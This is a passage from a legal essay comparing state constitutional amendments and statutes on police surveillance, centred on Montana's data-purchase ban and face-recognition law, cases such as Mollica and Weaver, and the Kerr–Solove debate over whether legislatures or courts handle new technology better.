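The Woodstock defendants won because their state judge looked at how the local police and the Border Patrol had worked together. New Hampshire's constitution requires police to have a reasonable suspicion before they use a drug-sniffing dog, but federal law does not. Woodstock's police chief told a newspaper that the Border Patrol had "a lot more leeway". The agents ran the dogs and gave the police any drugs in amounts too small for a federal case. According to the ACLU of New Hampshire, Judge Thomas Rappa ruled in May 2018 that the state constitution applied because the defendants were in a state court, even though federal agents had seized the drugs. He also found a Fourth Amendment violation. The attorney general did not appeal, the Valley News reported, so no higher court has considered the judge's reasoning.

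Bissonnette (2018), in *State Judge Finds New Hampshire Border Patrol Checkpoint Unconstitutional*, reported that federal authorities said the ruling "does not affect" the Border Patrol's power to run checkpoints. He told readers not to believe the claim. It was correct about the state constitution, but agents who cannot pass drugs to local prosecutors have much less reason to look for them.

New Jersey's courts have considered a harder case, in which federal officers may have acted alone. The officers obtained a hotel's records of guests' phone calls without a warrant, which the state constitution forbids New Jersey's own police to do, and gave the records to state police. In *State v. Mollica*, the Appellate Division reasoned that using the records would reward conduct the state constitution condemns. But in 1989 the New Jersey Supreme Court held in the same case that the state may use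 evidence that federal officers gathered lawfully on their own. If state officers helped to plan or carry out the search, the state constitution applies.

A Missouri court following *Mollica* would admit data the NSA collected without a warrant, unless Missouri police had taken part in collecting it. The Tenth Amendment Center (2014) had expected Missouri's amendment to keep such data out of the state's courts.

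Washington reached the Center's result with different wording. In *State v. Williams* (1980), which the New Jersey Appellate Division discussed, Washington's highest court excluded recordings that federal agents had made in violation of the state's privacy statute. The statute makes unlawful recordings inadmissible in the state's courts, so it governs trials as well as officers' conduct. A drafter who wants to keep federally gathered data out of state courts should write the same kind of rule.

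No state can require federal courts to exclude evidence. If a Missouri officer violates the clause in the state constitution and gives the evidence obtained to a federal prosecutor, the federal judge will ask only whether the officer violated federal law.

### Data that crosses state lines or passes through vendors

A state's constitution does not bind police in another state, just as it does not bind federal agents. In *People v. Blair* (1979), California's Supreme Court admitted phone records that federal agents had lawfully obtained elsewhere, even though California police would have needed more authority to get them. An officer in a state with a strict clause might receive broker data from police in another state in the same way. The illustrative clause would not stop this, because paragraph (a) covers records from "a private holder", not from another police force.

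Outgoing data is easier to control, because a town's own police decide whether to share it. But shared systems make that decision hard to notice. Epstein describes products that gather data from many kinds of devices into one central database. Once a town joins such a system, officers elsewhere may be able to search its data without asking each time.

In August 2025 Illinois's secretary of state, Alexi Giannoulias, announced that an audit had found Flock had let Customs and Border Protection search plate data from Illinois cameras. State law restricts the use of that data for immigration enforcement. Flock acknowledged running pilot programmes with federal agencies and said it had paused them. A state constitutional clause would not have bound Flock, a private company, or the federal agency, but it could have bound the towns by forbidding them to store data with any vendor whose contract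 allows the vendor to give others access.

### A request to a federal colleague

Suppose a state constitution forbids police to identify people by face recognition without a warrant. A state trooper photographs a man at a protest and sends the picture to a friend at ICE, who runs it through Mobile Fortify and replies with a name.

The state constitution does not bind the friend, so he has not violated it. The trooper's lawyer will argue that the trooper hasn't either, since he used no software. A judge who followed Rappa or *Mollica* would probably reject that argument, because the trooper started the search and the friend ran it for him. If prosecutors charged the man in state court, the judge would probably exclude the match and whatever it led to. In federal court, the state clause would not help him.

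If the match was wrong and the trooper let the man go after an hour of questioning, there would be no evidence to exclude. He could seek damages in Montana or Michigan. In New Hampshire he would have to persuade a court that he had no other adequate remedy, and in Missouri he would probably get nothing under the state constitution. An injunction would be hard to get anywhere unless he could show that the trooper was likely to do it again.

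The result changes if the friend recognises the man in the news and volunteers the name. Under *Mollica*, the state could use the information because the trooper didn't ask for it. If the friend sends tips every week because he knows the trooper can't run the searches himself, the arrangement resembles Woodstock. A judge would need to see the messages between them, and the man may never learn that they exist.

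These sentences, added to the illustrative clause, would cover most of this:

> No public body may ask or knowingly allow another government or a private company to do for it what this section forbids. Courts of this state shall not admit evidence obtained in violation of this section, even if officers acted in good faith. Any person whose information a public body has obtained, linked or used in violation of this section may sue for damages and an injunction, and no immunity applies.

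"Knowingly allow" is meant for the weekly tips. It would also apply to a trooper who accepts another state's plate sightings of a kidnapper's car, so the clause would need the emergency exception as well. Police would reasonably complain that they can't always tell how a colleague elsewhere got information. Limiting the rule to what they know partly answers that complaint, but it gives them a reason not to ask how the information was obtained.

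## Constitutional text compared with statutes

If the trooper who sent a protester's photograph to a friend at ICE worked in Montana, his request for a face-recognition search would break a state statute. Since 2023 Montana has forbidden state and local officers to request such a search or obtain its results, except under rules for serious crimes, missing people and dead people. The protester could sue for damages and lawyers' fees. The words that Montana's voters added to the state constitution's search clause in 2022 would help the protester much less, because he would first have to persuade a court that running his picture through an app was a search.

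Montana protects electronic data in both its constitution and detailed statutes, which makes it the best place to compare the two. The statutes cover more of the five test cases and give clearer remedies, but they are easier to weaken. In 2025, Montana's legislators removed a safeguard from one of the statutes in the same bill that added a new protection.

### Twelve years of Montana statutes

Legislators began with a 2013 law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Location Information Privacy* (2026), that requires a warrant to get the location of an electronic device. Officers do not need one if the owner has reported the device stolen, the user has agreed or called for help, or someone's life may be at risk. Courts may not admit evidence obtained in violation of the law. The U.S. Supreme Court adopted a narrower version of this rule five years later in *Carpenter* and did not extend it to short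 periods until *Chatrie*.

Three more statutes followed in 2017. The Montana Legislature's *HB 147* requires a warrant for data stored on a device, unless the owner consents, the owner has made the data public, or another listed exception applies. A second limited how officers could get the contents of messages from service providers, and a third restricted plate readers. In 2021 the Montana Legislature's *HB 479* extended the second statute from message contents to all electronic communications except subscriber records, such as a customer's name and means of payment.

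When Montanans voted in 2022, officers already needed a judge's approval for most of what "electronic data and communications" clearly covers. The statutes did not cover purchases of data, face recognition or the linking of files. Legislators passed statutes on face recognition and data purchases in 2023 and 2025.

### What Montana's officials may not buy

In May 2025 Montana became the first state to close the "data broker loophole", according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025). The Montana Legislature's *Governmental entities may not purchase data* (2025) bars governmental entities from purchasing nine listed kinds of data unless they have a search warrant or an investigative subpoena from a court. The list includes electronic communications, records of bank transfers, phone companies' customer records, signals from tracking devices, precise geolocation data, pseudonymous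 data and sensitive data.

The last three terms come from the state's consumer privacy law. The Montana Legislature's *Definitions* (2023) treats geolocation data as precise if it locates a person within 1,750 feet (about 530 metres), which includes most location data from phone apps. Pseudonymous data is data that cannot be tied to a particular person without further information kept elsewhere. That covers much of what Fog Data Science was selling to police, a map of devices listed by advertising identifier. It also counters the argument, made by some sellers, that a device number is not about a person, which the illustrative clause does not rule out.

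But the list leaves out ordinary personal data. Under the 2023 definitions, a file with someone's name, home address and employer is neither pseudonymous nor sensitive. A Montana sheriff therefore can't buy a coded list of phones, but can apparently buy the names and addresses that would help identify their owners. The LexisNexis data that ICE plans to feed into Palantir may be mostly ordinary personal data. Descriptions of the law tend to miss this gap. palabra's *A New Data Privacy Law In Montana Aims to Protect Everyone*, for example, lists relatives' identities among the data that agencies can no longer buy, but the 2023 definition of sensitive data does not mention relatives.

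The ban borrows its definitions from the consumer law, so a later change to that law can also change what police may buy. The Montana Legislature's *SB 297* (2025) amended that definitions section in the same session.

The purchase ban has a second gap because it doesn't cover gifts. Under the Montana Legislature's *Voluntary disclosure of electronic communications* (2023), nothing in the part of the code that now contains the ban prohibits a company from volunteering communications data if no other law forbids it. The bill that the Montana Legislature (2025) first considered would have repealed the voluntary disclosure section and protected subscriber records, but the enacted version does neither. A vendor could also argue that an agency with a subscription to a search tool has bought a service and not the data in it. A judge who considered the ban's purpose would probably reject that argument,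 but the word "purchase" alone doesn't resolve the question.

EFF's main complaint was about subpoenas. Under the Montana Legislature's *Issuance of subpoena* (2025), a prosecutor who asks a judge to order someone to produce records normally has to swear only that the administration of justice requires it. For "constitutionally protected material", such as medical records, the prosecutor must show a compelling state interest and probable cause that someone has committed an offence. EFF's complaint is therefore fair for ordinary records but too strong for protected ones.

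In the same bill, legislators changed the 2017 rule on demands to service providers. The 2021 wording required a warrant or subpoena issued "upon a finding of probable cause", a phrase that no longer appears in the Montana Legislature's *Search warrant or investigative subpoena required* (2025). Warrants need probable cause anyway, but a subpoena for someone's messages now needs it only if the messages count as constitutionally protected. Legislators may not have meant to lower the standard, because the title of the Montana Legislature's *SB 282* (2025) describes a bill that prohibits agencies from getting electronic communications "except by a search warrant".

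A defence lawyer can argue that voters gave electronic communications constitutional protection when they adopted the 2022 amendment, so a prosecutor needs probable cause even to subpoena them. The 1972 privacy right would support the same argument, perhaps more strongly. No reported decision seems to have settled the point.

### Faces, plates and linked files

Montana's face-recognition law came out of two years of study by legislators, Montana Public Radio reported in March 2023. Its lead sponsor, Kenneth Bogner, had also sponsored the constitutional amendment. The Montana Legislature's *Facial Recognition for Government Use Act* prohibits "continuous facial surveillance", which it defines as using face recognition for the general monitoring of public places, whether software scans live video or stored footage. Agencies may not obtain, access, request or contract for such surveillance.

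Those verbs would cover a Montana police department that received alerts from a privately run camera network, as the New Orleans police did, because the department would be obtaining or accessing continuous surveillance, whoever owned the cameras. A court would not have to decide whether anyone had been searched or whether a face on a public street is private.

Police can still use face recognition on a single image, but they need a warrant and probable cause to believe that the unidentified person committed, witnessed or was the victim of a serious crime. In an emergency they can search first and get the warrant within 24 hours. A match can't be the only basis for probable cause, and prosecutors must tell defendants about the search before trial. K96 FM's *Montana Senator Fights Back Against Facial Recognition and License Plate Readers* (2026) calls the exceptions "hidden loopholes", though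 the text states most of them openly. A less obvious gap is that the law covers only faces, so it doesn't apply to software that follows a person across several cameras by gait or clothing.

Montana's plate-reader statute, *Use of license plate reader prohibited* (2025), is looser. It bans state and local use on public highways but exempts police who have a written policy and search for a listed reason. The reasons include stolen cars, outstanding warrants, missing or endangered people, major crimes, and vehicles that were near a recent crime and may be connected to it. A match alone doesn't justify a stop, and agencies must keep a permanent record of who looks at the data. The Oklahoma deputy who looked up a car because of its California plate would have had no listed reason, but the Texas sheriff who searched 83,000 cameras for one woman could have cited the endangered-person category.

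These laws do not limit the linking of records that an agency already holds. HB 147 expressly preserves an agency's ability to "use, maintain, or store" information on its own devices, and legislators kept that sentence in 2025. They knew how to describe automated inference, because the consumer privacy law defines "profiling" as automated processing that evaluates or predicts things such as a person's health, behaviour or movements. But that law regulates companies, so under these statutes a Montana retailer has to consider profiling, while a Montana agency that runs the same software over its own files does not.

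| Test case | 2022 amendment, on its words | Montana's statutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Location data demanded from a company | Covered, but adds little to *Chatrie* | Warrant required since 2013 |
| 2. The same data bought from a broker | Uncertain | Barred without a warrant or subpoena; gifts still allowed |
| 3. Plate records searched across towns | Uncertain | Allowed for listed reasons |
| 4. Live face recognition | Probably not covered | Barred |
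| 5. Linking records already held | Covered only if a query is a new search | Not restricted |

The statutes do at least as well as the amendment in the first four cases. In the fifth, only the amendment gives a lawyer an argument. Neither the amendment nor the statutes bind ICE. palabra reports that Daniel Emrich, who sponsored the purchase ban, wanted to stop federal purchases too, but the Montana Legislature's *Definitions* (2025) limits "governmental entity" to state and local agencies and people acting for them.

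### Who can enforce them

Anything that officials buy in breach of the ban is inadmissible in civil, criminal and administrative proceedings, and officers can't cite it in an affidavit to get a warrant. Unlike federal law, the Montana Legislature's *Admissibility of proof* (2025) contains no good-faith exception, so officers who misunderstood the law would still lose the evidence.

The purchase ban does less for a person who is not prosecuted. It names only the attorney general as able to sue an agency that breaks it, and Montana's attorney general also runs the state's Department of Justice, which investigates crimes alongside the agencies in question. The constitution may offer more, because *Dorwart* allows damages for violations of the search clause and the privacy right. Someone whose location history a sheriff bought could sue under those provisions, but would have to show that the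 purchase was unconstitutional. The plaintiff could cite the statute as evidence of what Montanans consider private, as Washington's court did with a state interception statute in *Hinton*.

The face-recognition law itself gives people a right to sue. According to FindLaw's *Penalty* (2024), a court can award $10,000 or actual damages, whichever is greater, for the worst violations of its main prohibitions, plus lawyers' fees. With fixed sums, judges don't have to put a dollar value on an hour of unlawful tracking. Fixed sums also make it easier to find a lawyer than it was for Dorwart, who won but had to pay his own. A constitution could authorise the same remedies, though few drafters would want to include a dollar amount, because inflation would reduce its value and only another vote could raise it.

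At the other extreme, the plate-reader section subjects an officer who breaks it to penalties under the state's code of ethics for public employees. It does not exclude evidence from unlawful police searches or mention lawsuits by drivers, so the protection depends on somebody inside the agency noticing a violation.

All of this assumes that people find out about the surveillance. The face-recognition bill required local police to report each year how many searches they ran, for which offences, and how many arrests resulted. It also required the state to pass these figures to legislators. None of the four amended constitutions requires similar reporting.

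### How long statutes last

In 2021 Virginia's General Assembly barred local and campus police from using face recognition unless a later statute expressly allowed it. The ban took effect that July. A year later a new statute allowed police to use the technology for a list of purposes, if the software reached 98% accuracy in federal tests across demographic groups. The new law still prohibited tracking people live in public, and officers could not rely on a match to obtain a warrant.

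The New Orleans city council banned police use of face recognition in December 2020, and in July 2022 it allowed searches for suspects in violent crimes. After it came to light in 2025 that police were receiving live face recognition alerts, council members considered an ordinance that would have allowed the alerts.

These usual examples do show how easily statutes erode, but Virginia and New Orleans both ended up with roughly the rule Montana started with, under which police may search for a suspect in listed circumstances but may not scan crowds. Montana's law has kept its main prohibitions since 2023. A total ban gives police a reason to return to the legislature every year, and a single murder can give them an argument. A rule that lets them use the technology with permission gives them less to complain about. Three jurisdictions are not many, and Montana has had only two legislative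 sessions since it passed its law, counting one in early 2027, so this may look different in five years.

Statutes that require warrants for data have lasted longer. California's Electronic Communications Privacy Act, passed in 2015, requires a warrant to get people's data from their devices or from the companies that hold it, and covers location and other records as well as messages. It also requires notice to the person and lets defendants ask a judge to suppress evidence. The state's 1982 crime measure, which had left defendants with little reason to invoke California's privacy right, made the act harder to pass. Under that measure, legislators can exclude relevant evidence only by a two-thirds vote of each house. The act passed with that majority and has been in force for almost eleven years.

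Utah passed a similar act in 2019. It requires a warrant for data held by third parties, subject to consent and the usual exceptions, and the legislature approved it unanimously, according to the Mackinac Center (2020), a free-market research institute. In 2023 Utah's legislators added rules for geofence warrants. Companies must first give officers anonymised records, and officers must return to a judge before learning whose phones the records came from. Justice Jackson wanted this sort of rule in *Chatrie* three years later.

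Constitutional text has a better record of staying in place than statutes, but Florida and California show that it can be undone in other ways. Florida's search clause protected people from undercover transmitters until voters tied it to federal law in 1982. Missouri's 2014 text remains unchanged, but there is no reported case in which it restrained an officer. A clause can last a long time and still have little value if courts give it no effect.

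Montana loosened its protection less dramatically than Virginia did, and probably in a more common way. Nobody had to campaign against privacy, because legislators simply deleted a phrase about probable cause from a subsection of a bill that its supporters, including EFF, celebrated as a victory. An ordinary legislature could not have deleted a probable cause requirement from a constitution this way, because the change would have had to appear on the ballot.

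### Correcting a mistake

Emrich introduced the purchase ban in February 2025. It became law in May and took effect on October 1, less than eight months after its introduction. The constitutional amendment passed the legislature in 2021 and went to voters in November 2022.

Montana's legislature, which meets in regular session only in odd-numbered years, could add gifts and home addresses to the purchase ban by majority vote in 2027. It could also propose a constitutional amendment adding data to the things that a warrant must describe, the phrase that Montana's drafters left out when they copied Missouri's constitution. But the amendment would need the votes of two-thirds of all legislators and would normally reach voters in November 2028.

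Though two years is not a long wait by constitutional standards, correction is unlikely because someone has to notice the error and care enough to campaign. Missouri's voters could have overruled the *Charter* decision at any election since 2015 by adding a sentence to the state constitution telling courts not to follow federal law, but no such measure has reached the ballot. A legislator who sits on a judiciary committee every session is more likely to revisit a defective statute than a coalition that disbanded after winning its referendum is to revisit a defective amendment.

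The same speed helps police and vendors. They attend committee hearings too, and the changes to Montana's bills between introduction and passage mostly favored them. An early version of the face-recognition bill would have let only the state's Department of Justice run searches, and local police would have had to ask it to run theirs. Under the enacted text in Counsel Stack's *Use Of Facial Recognition Technology By Law Enforcement* (2026), local police can run their own.

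### Federal bills and limits on companies

A federal statute could bind ICE and the Pentagon, which no state law can. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, first introduced in 2021, would have stopped law-enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get. The House passed it 219 to 199 in April 2024. The Senate never took it up, and it lapsed when that Congress ended.

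Supporters have since tried to attach the idea to a law Congress has more reason to pass. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, including their messages with Americans. Brown (2026), a voting-rights organiser, urged Congress in *Civil rights era surveillance threatened dissent. AI is a bigger threat* to pass the bipartisan Government Surveillance Reform Act, which would address both warrantless searches and data purchases. By October the vote on renewing Section 702 had stalled, and Brown expected it in the session after the November elections. Opponents of reform need only a renewal without changes, so supporters have more to do before the end of the year.

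State statutes can limit federal agencies indirectly by restricting the companies that sell them data. Joffe-Block (2026) reports in *Privacy advocates call on Maryland to investigate data brokers* that Maryland has one of the strictest data-privacy laws in the country, and that advocates there want the state to investigate brokers they say are breaking it by selling data to police and federal immigration agencies. Their complaint suggests that this approach is promising but will not change the market unless officials enforce the law.

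AI vendors can also set limits in their contracts. In 2026, Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September. A vendor's limits may therefore not last if a powerful enough customer objects.

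### Are legislatures better than courts at this?

*The Fourth Amendment and New Technologies* (2004), by Orin Kerr, makes the best-known argument for leaving new technology to legislatures. Kerr argued that courts rule on a technology only when a case reaches them, often years after the technology has changed. They see the facts of one dispute, depend on the parties for information, and set precedents that are hard to revise. Legislators can hold hearings, write detailed rules before any dispute arises, and amend them. Kerr also pointed out that statutes provided most of the protection Americans then had against wiretapping and access to email. He concluded that judges should be cautious about extending the Fourth Amendment while a technology is still changing.

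Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar, replied the next year in *Fourth Amendment Codification and Professor Kerr's Misguided Call for Judicial Deference*. He thought Kerr was comparing actual courts with an idealized legislature. Congress had left large gaps in its surveillance statutes for many years, and some of the statutes had no rule excluding unlawfully obtained evidence. Solove also argued that judges can learn about technology from experts, and that legislators are not technical experts either. If courts hold back because Congress could act, people have no protection when it doesn't.

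Montana's experience supports Kerr's view that legislatures can act faster and with more knowledge than courts. Its legislators protected phone location data five years before the Supreme Court did and prohibited live face recognition before any high court had ruled on it. They studied face recognition for two years, whereas the judges in *McClain* had a single murder case and a brief that didn't mention the state's data clause. The statutes are also far more precise than any opinion discussed here. No judge could plausibly have written Montana's list of reasons for searching license plate data, or the 24-hour deadline.

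Congress's recent record supports Solove's argument. Between 2021 and 2026, as language models became able to read the data, Congress failed to decide whether agencies may buy data that they need a warrant to demand. EFF described Montana as the first state to restrict such purchases by law, which means that in May 2025 police in the other 49 states could buy the data from brokers without breaking a law of this kind.

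The Montana record shows another weakness in Kerr's argument. He counts it as a strength that legislatures can easily amend a rule, and most people would agree in the case of HB 479, which widened a rule that covered only the contents of messages. But the legislature used the same power to remove the words about probable cause. Easy amendment is an advantage only if the people who keep watching the statute want it to work, and after the publicity fades those people are often prosecutors.

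Neither scholar was writing about state constitutional amendments, which don't fit neatly on either side. Legislators write an amendment, voters approve it, and courts then decide what it means. The Mackinac Center supported Michigan's 2020 amendment by quoting Justice Alito's view in *Riley* that legislatures are "in a better position than we are" to respond to change, but Alito was arguing for statutes. Adding "electronic data" to a search clause leaves the hard questions about such data to judges.

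### Detailed constitutions

Mila Versteeg and Emily Zackin's work suggests that a constitution could serve the same purpose as a statute. In *Constitutions Unentrenched* (2016) they argue that the US Constitution is unusual because it is short and almost impossible to amend. Most national constitutions and nearly all American state constitutions are long, and people amend them often. Versteeg and Zackin argue that frequent amendment can help a constitution bind officials, though scholars tend to see it as a defect that leaves the text unable to bind anyone. Voters who distrust officials give them precise instructions and revise the instructions when officials or judges get around them. A brief, permanent text leaves more to judges, since nobody can easily correct their decisions.

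Florida's 1982 conformity rule is a good example of the mechanism, since voters wrote one precise instruction and got what they wanted in *Hume*. California's voters did much the same with evidence. Judges followed both instructions far more closely than Missouri's judges followed "electronic communications and data". But voters in both Florida and California used the power to loosen a restraint on police. This does not refute Versteeg and Zackin's theory, which is about whether officials obey the voters, but it matters to anyone who wants permanent privacy protection.

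The four data amendments have too little detail to test the theory. They are nearly as brief as the Fourth Amendment and much easier to repeal. Putting Montana's purchase ban into the state constitution would test it. Officials could not argue that buying isn't searching, and legislators could not quietly drop a safeguard. But voters would have to approve a list that includes "a tone-only paging device" and cross-references to a consumer statute, and fixing any gap would require another referendum.

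A detailed clause could be much shorter if it listed acts and left the kinds of data to statute, as the illustrative clause does. It would keep the word "purchase", the part of SB 282 that courts are least likely to infer on their own. Drafters would still be unable to foresee every act worth naming.

### Does a constitutional minimum push legislators to act?

Supporters of an amendment sometimes answer the case for statutes by arguing that amendments and statutes reinforce each other. In their view, a constitutional right requires legislators to fill in the details and sets a minimum level of protection that statutes can't go below.

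The order of events in Montana gives this argument little support. The location law and the three 2017 statutes came before the amendment. The face-recognition law and the purchase ban came after it, but legislators had begun studying face recognition before the vote. Bogner sponsored the amendment and the face-recognition law, and his name is on the purchase ban too. It is more likely that a group of legislators who cared about surveillance produced all of these measures than that the amendment led to the later statutes.

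The other three states are weaker evidence for it. None of them had banned data purchases by the time Montana did in 2025, although Missouri's amendment was then almost eleven years old, New Hampshire's more than six and Michigan's more than four. New Hampshire's House passed a bill about personal information in 2025, but the Senate killed it. Utah had no constitutional clause naming data when it passed its 2019 act.

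Congress has passed privacy laws after Supreme Court rulings both for and against privacy. After the Court's 1967 eavesdropping decisions, including *Katz*, Congress passed the 1968 federal wiretap law, which set out the warrant procedure the Court had called for. In 1976, *Miller* left bank records outside the Fourth Amendment, and two years later Congress passed the Right to Financial Privacy Act. But Congress passed no comparable law on location records after *Carpenter*, a clear win for privacy. Prominent rulings seem to draw legislators' attention whichever side wins, and the four amendments have produced very few of them.

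A drafter can tie constitutional text to legislation more closely than has happened historically. Under the illustrative clause, a programme that can't use warrants is unlawful until legislators authorise it, so officials who want the programme must seek a statute. Virginia's 2021 law similarly prohibited face recognition until authorised by the General Assembly, which passed a statute within a year. If the prohibition had been in the constitution and included a compelling-interest test, a court could then have asked whether the statute's 98% accuracy standard and listed purposes met that test.

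The Montana record also suggests which rules are worth putting in the constitution by referendum. The list of data types, the reporting dates, the accuracy threshold and the categories of plate search belong in a statute, because they will need to change. The standard for getting the data is worth a referendum. "Probable cause" has not needed updating since 1791, yet the phrase disappeared from Montana's law in 2025.

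## How constitutional text about technology goes out of date

"Probable cause" has lasted since 1791 partly because it describes how strong an officer's evidence must be, a standard that doesn't depend on particular technology. Words for devices and data go out of date much faster. A clause can also go out of date because it names the wrong act, suggests that anything it omits is unprotected, or ties protection to the year the clause was adopted.

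### New York's telephones and telegraphs

In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal agents had not carried out a search when they tapped a bootlegger's phone lines, because they had not entered his property or taken anything tangible. New York's constitutional convention responded ten years later with a new section 12, which voters approved on November 8, 1938 (Counsel Stack, *New York Constitution*). Its first paragraph copies the Fourth Amendment. The second protects against "unreasonable interception of telephone and telegraph communications" (New York State Senate, *Security against unreasonable searches, seizures and interceptions*). Congress had already restricted wiretapping in 1934, but the U.S. Supreme Court did not extend the Fourth Amendment to phone calls until 1967, the year of *Katz*.

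The warrant conditions in the second paragraph went out of date before its words for technology did. The paragraph requires only "reasonable ground to believe" that police will find evidence of a crime. New York's legislators used nearly the same words in an eavesdropping statute, which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down in *Berger v. New York* (1967), partly because officers did not have to name the crime or describe the conversations they wanted. Police can therefore satisfy the 1938 paragraph and still violate the Fourth Amendment.

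Judges have coped fairly well with devices that the 1938 delegates never saw. A mobile call is still a telephone call, and in *The People v. Joseph Schneider* (Counsel Stack), a 2021 case in New York's highest court, nobody disputed that police need a warrant to listen in on one. An opinion in the case explained the rule through the Fourth Amendment decisions *Olmstead*, *Katz* and *Carpenter*. In *People v. Weaver* (2009), the same court held that police had violated section 12 by hiding a GPS tracker on a man's van for 65 days without a warrant. A tracker is neither a telephone nor a telegraph, so only the section's general, technology-neutral first paragraph could apply, which New Yorkers had adopted on the same day as the technology-specific one.

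New York's Penal Law also still uses the old terms. The September 2025 version on WomensLaw's *Estatutos seleccionados de Nueva York* defines wiretapping as overhearing or recording "a telephonic or telegraphic communication". Legislators dealt with electronic communications by adding separate definitions.

### Interception, access and inference

The word "interception" in New York's 1938 clause has caused more trouble than the technologies the clause names. It suits a phone conversation, which police must capture as it happens, but an email leaves a copy that they can read later. In *Steve Jackson Games v. U.S. Secret Service* (1994), the Fifth Circuit held that agents who seized a computer holding 162 private emails that the recipients had not yet read had not "intercepted" them, because in federal wiretap law the word means catching a message in transit. If a New York judge read the clause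 the same way, stored messages would be protected only by the general paragraph and by statutes.

Two New York advocacy groups consider those statutes weak. In its *Legislative Memo on The New York Electronic Communications Privacy Act*, the NYCLU urged legislators to act because police were relying on outdated laws to read emails and texts without proper judicial oversight. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project regretted that New York had not passed a law like California's 2015 act.

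The verb also excludes the numbers a person dials. In *People v. Guerra* (1985), New York's highest court held that neither the state nor the federal constitution protected them. It agreed with *Smith*, although only New York's constitution mentions telephones.

The search clause in Illinois's 1970 constitution protects people against "interceptions of communications by eavesdropping devices or other means". The words "or other means" let it cover new ways of intercepting communications, so it would apply to spyware on a phone as well as a wiretap. But it would not cover buying a message log, because that is not an interception. The clause's separate ban on unreasonable "invasions of privacy" has been more useful for protecting records. An Illinois appeals court relied on it in *People v. Nesbitt* (2010) to protect bank records, which *Miller* leaves outside the Fourth Amendment.

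Missouri, Michigan and Montana chose the word "access", which fits stored data much better than "interception" does but fits inference badly. A police department that runs a model over its own files has not accessed anything it did not already have. A department could avoid access even to a company's files by asking the company to run the model and report only which customers probably visited a certain clinic. A challenger would answer that the report is itself data that police accessed. That is a decent argument, but it would protect only the report, not the company's analysis of all the other customers.

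### What a list leaves out

Lawyers often infer that a list excludes whatever it does not mention. Chief Justice Taft reasoned this way in *Olmstead*, reading the Fourth Amendment's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" as a list of material things that did not include a telephone conversation. In *Oliver v. United States* (1984), the Court relied partly on the same list to hold that police may enter fenced farmland without a warrant, because a field is not an "effect".

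Adding "electronic data" to a constitution fixes one omission but strengthens the argument that anything still unlisted is unprotected. A Missouri prosecutor could argue that voters who thought data needed a mention must have considered the old words too narrow, and that they chose not to add DNA, scent or body heat. No reported decision in the three states seems to have accepted this argument. The *Charter* ruling weakens it, because if the new words only confirmed what the old ones already covered, leaving something out doesn't show that voters thought it was unprotected.

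When James Madison drafted the Bill of Rights, he faced the objection that listing some rights would imply that people had no others. He responded with what became the Ninth Amendment, which forbids reading the list as a denial of other rights that people keep. A state clause on AI surveillance could include a similar sentence without becoming much longer. The sentence would probably have little effect, because courts have hardly ever decided a case on the Ninth Amendment.

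### Missouri's "as they are now"

Under Missouri's 2014 ballot question, people would be secure in their data "as they are now likewise secure" in their homes and papers. "Now" meant August 2014, when the U.S. Supreme Court had decided *Riley* but not *Carpenter*, and a paper handed to a bank had no Fourth Amendment protection. A judge who read "now" literally could hold that the amendment gives data only the protection that papers had at that time.

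While federal law gives more protection, the Missouri clause would add nothing, and nobody would notice because federal protection applies there anyway. A defence lawyer could instead read "now" as a minimum, as with "currently" in *Charter*. A court could also ignore the word, since it appears only in the ballot question.

The effect of a clause meant to preserve the balance between police and public depends on which year the drafter uses as a baseline. The blog Unenumerated (2005) criticized demands that new technology be as easy for governments to tap as the old phone network. It argued that supporters of these demands had conveniently chosen a high point of surveillance, when tapping a line meant splicing copper cable at a central exchange. The blog thought the world for which the Fourth Amendment was written was a fairer baseline. In 1791 no official could reconstruct a stranger's movements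 over the past month, so a clause that preserved that balance would rule out most plate-reader networks, while one that preserved the balance of 2026 would permit them.

### The 180-day rule

Statutes go out of date in the same ways. Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986, when storage was expensive and providers usually deleted their copy of an email once the customer had downloaded it. A message still on the server after six months looked abandoned. The Act therefore required a warrant for the contents of a message stored for 180 days or less, but let officers get an older one with a subpoena or a court order, normally with notice to the customer. Storage later became nearly free and people began keeping their email on the server, so the 1986 rule gave less protection to old messages that their owners had not abandoned.

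The line produced odd results. In 2012 a New York City judge let prosecutors get an Occupy Wall Street protester's tweets up to December 30, 2011 without a warrant, but required one for the December 31 tweets because he counted them as within the 180 days.

In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit held that the Fourth Amendment required agents to get a warrant for about 27,000 of a businessman's emails, whatever their age. The statute still treated emails differently once they were more than 180 days old, and a Justice Department official told Congress in 2013 that there was "no principled basis" for this distinction. The House voted 419 to 0 in 2016 to abolish it, but the bill died in the Senate. Statutes are easier to amend than constitutions, but the old text survived even though almost nobody defended it.

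### For and against naming technology

Most lawyers conclude that rules should avoid naming technology, but Paul Ohm, a law professor who formerly prosecuted computer crime, argued the opposite in *The Argument Against Technology Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010). He reasoned that a neutral law extends automatically to inventions that legislators never considered, and nobody has to justify the extension. A law that names a technology stops applying when the technology changes, so legislators have to debate the matter again. The 2001 USA PATRIOT Act illustrates his concern about unexamined extensions. It broadened a law on recording the numbers dialled on a phone line to cover internet addressing information under the same low standard, though internet records reveal far more.

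The third-party doctrine is an even better example for Ohm's side. Kerr has defended it as technologically neutral because it prevents criminals from using new services to hide what they once did in the open. A critic at the Cato Institute summarized that argument before disagreeing with it. The rule covered cancelled cheques in 1976. By 2015, according to *The False Hope of Missouri’s Amendment Nine*, two federal appeals courts had applied it to records of a phone's movements. Judges could do this without a new vote in Congress, and *Carpenter* did not stop them until 2018.

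The usual argument against specific rules is that they go out of date faster than general ones, and Kerr adds that rules tied to each technology can't anticipate the next one. He would reason by analogy instead, treating an email's contents like a sealed letter and its address like the envelope. Two examples support him: the New York constitution's paragraph on telephone and telegraph communications, and the federal 180-day rule for stored email. Ohm expected outdated rules to prompt new debate, but that hasn't happened in either case, and New York's paragraph has included the telegraph for 88 years.

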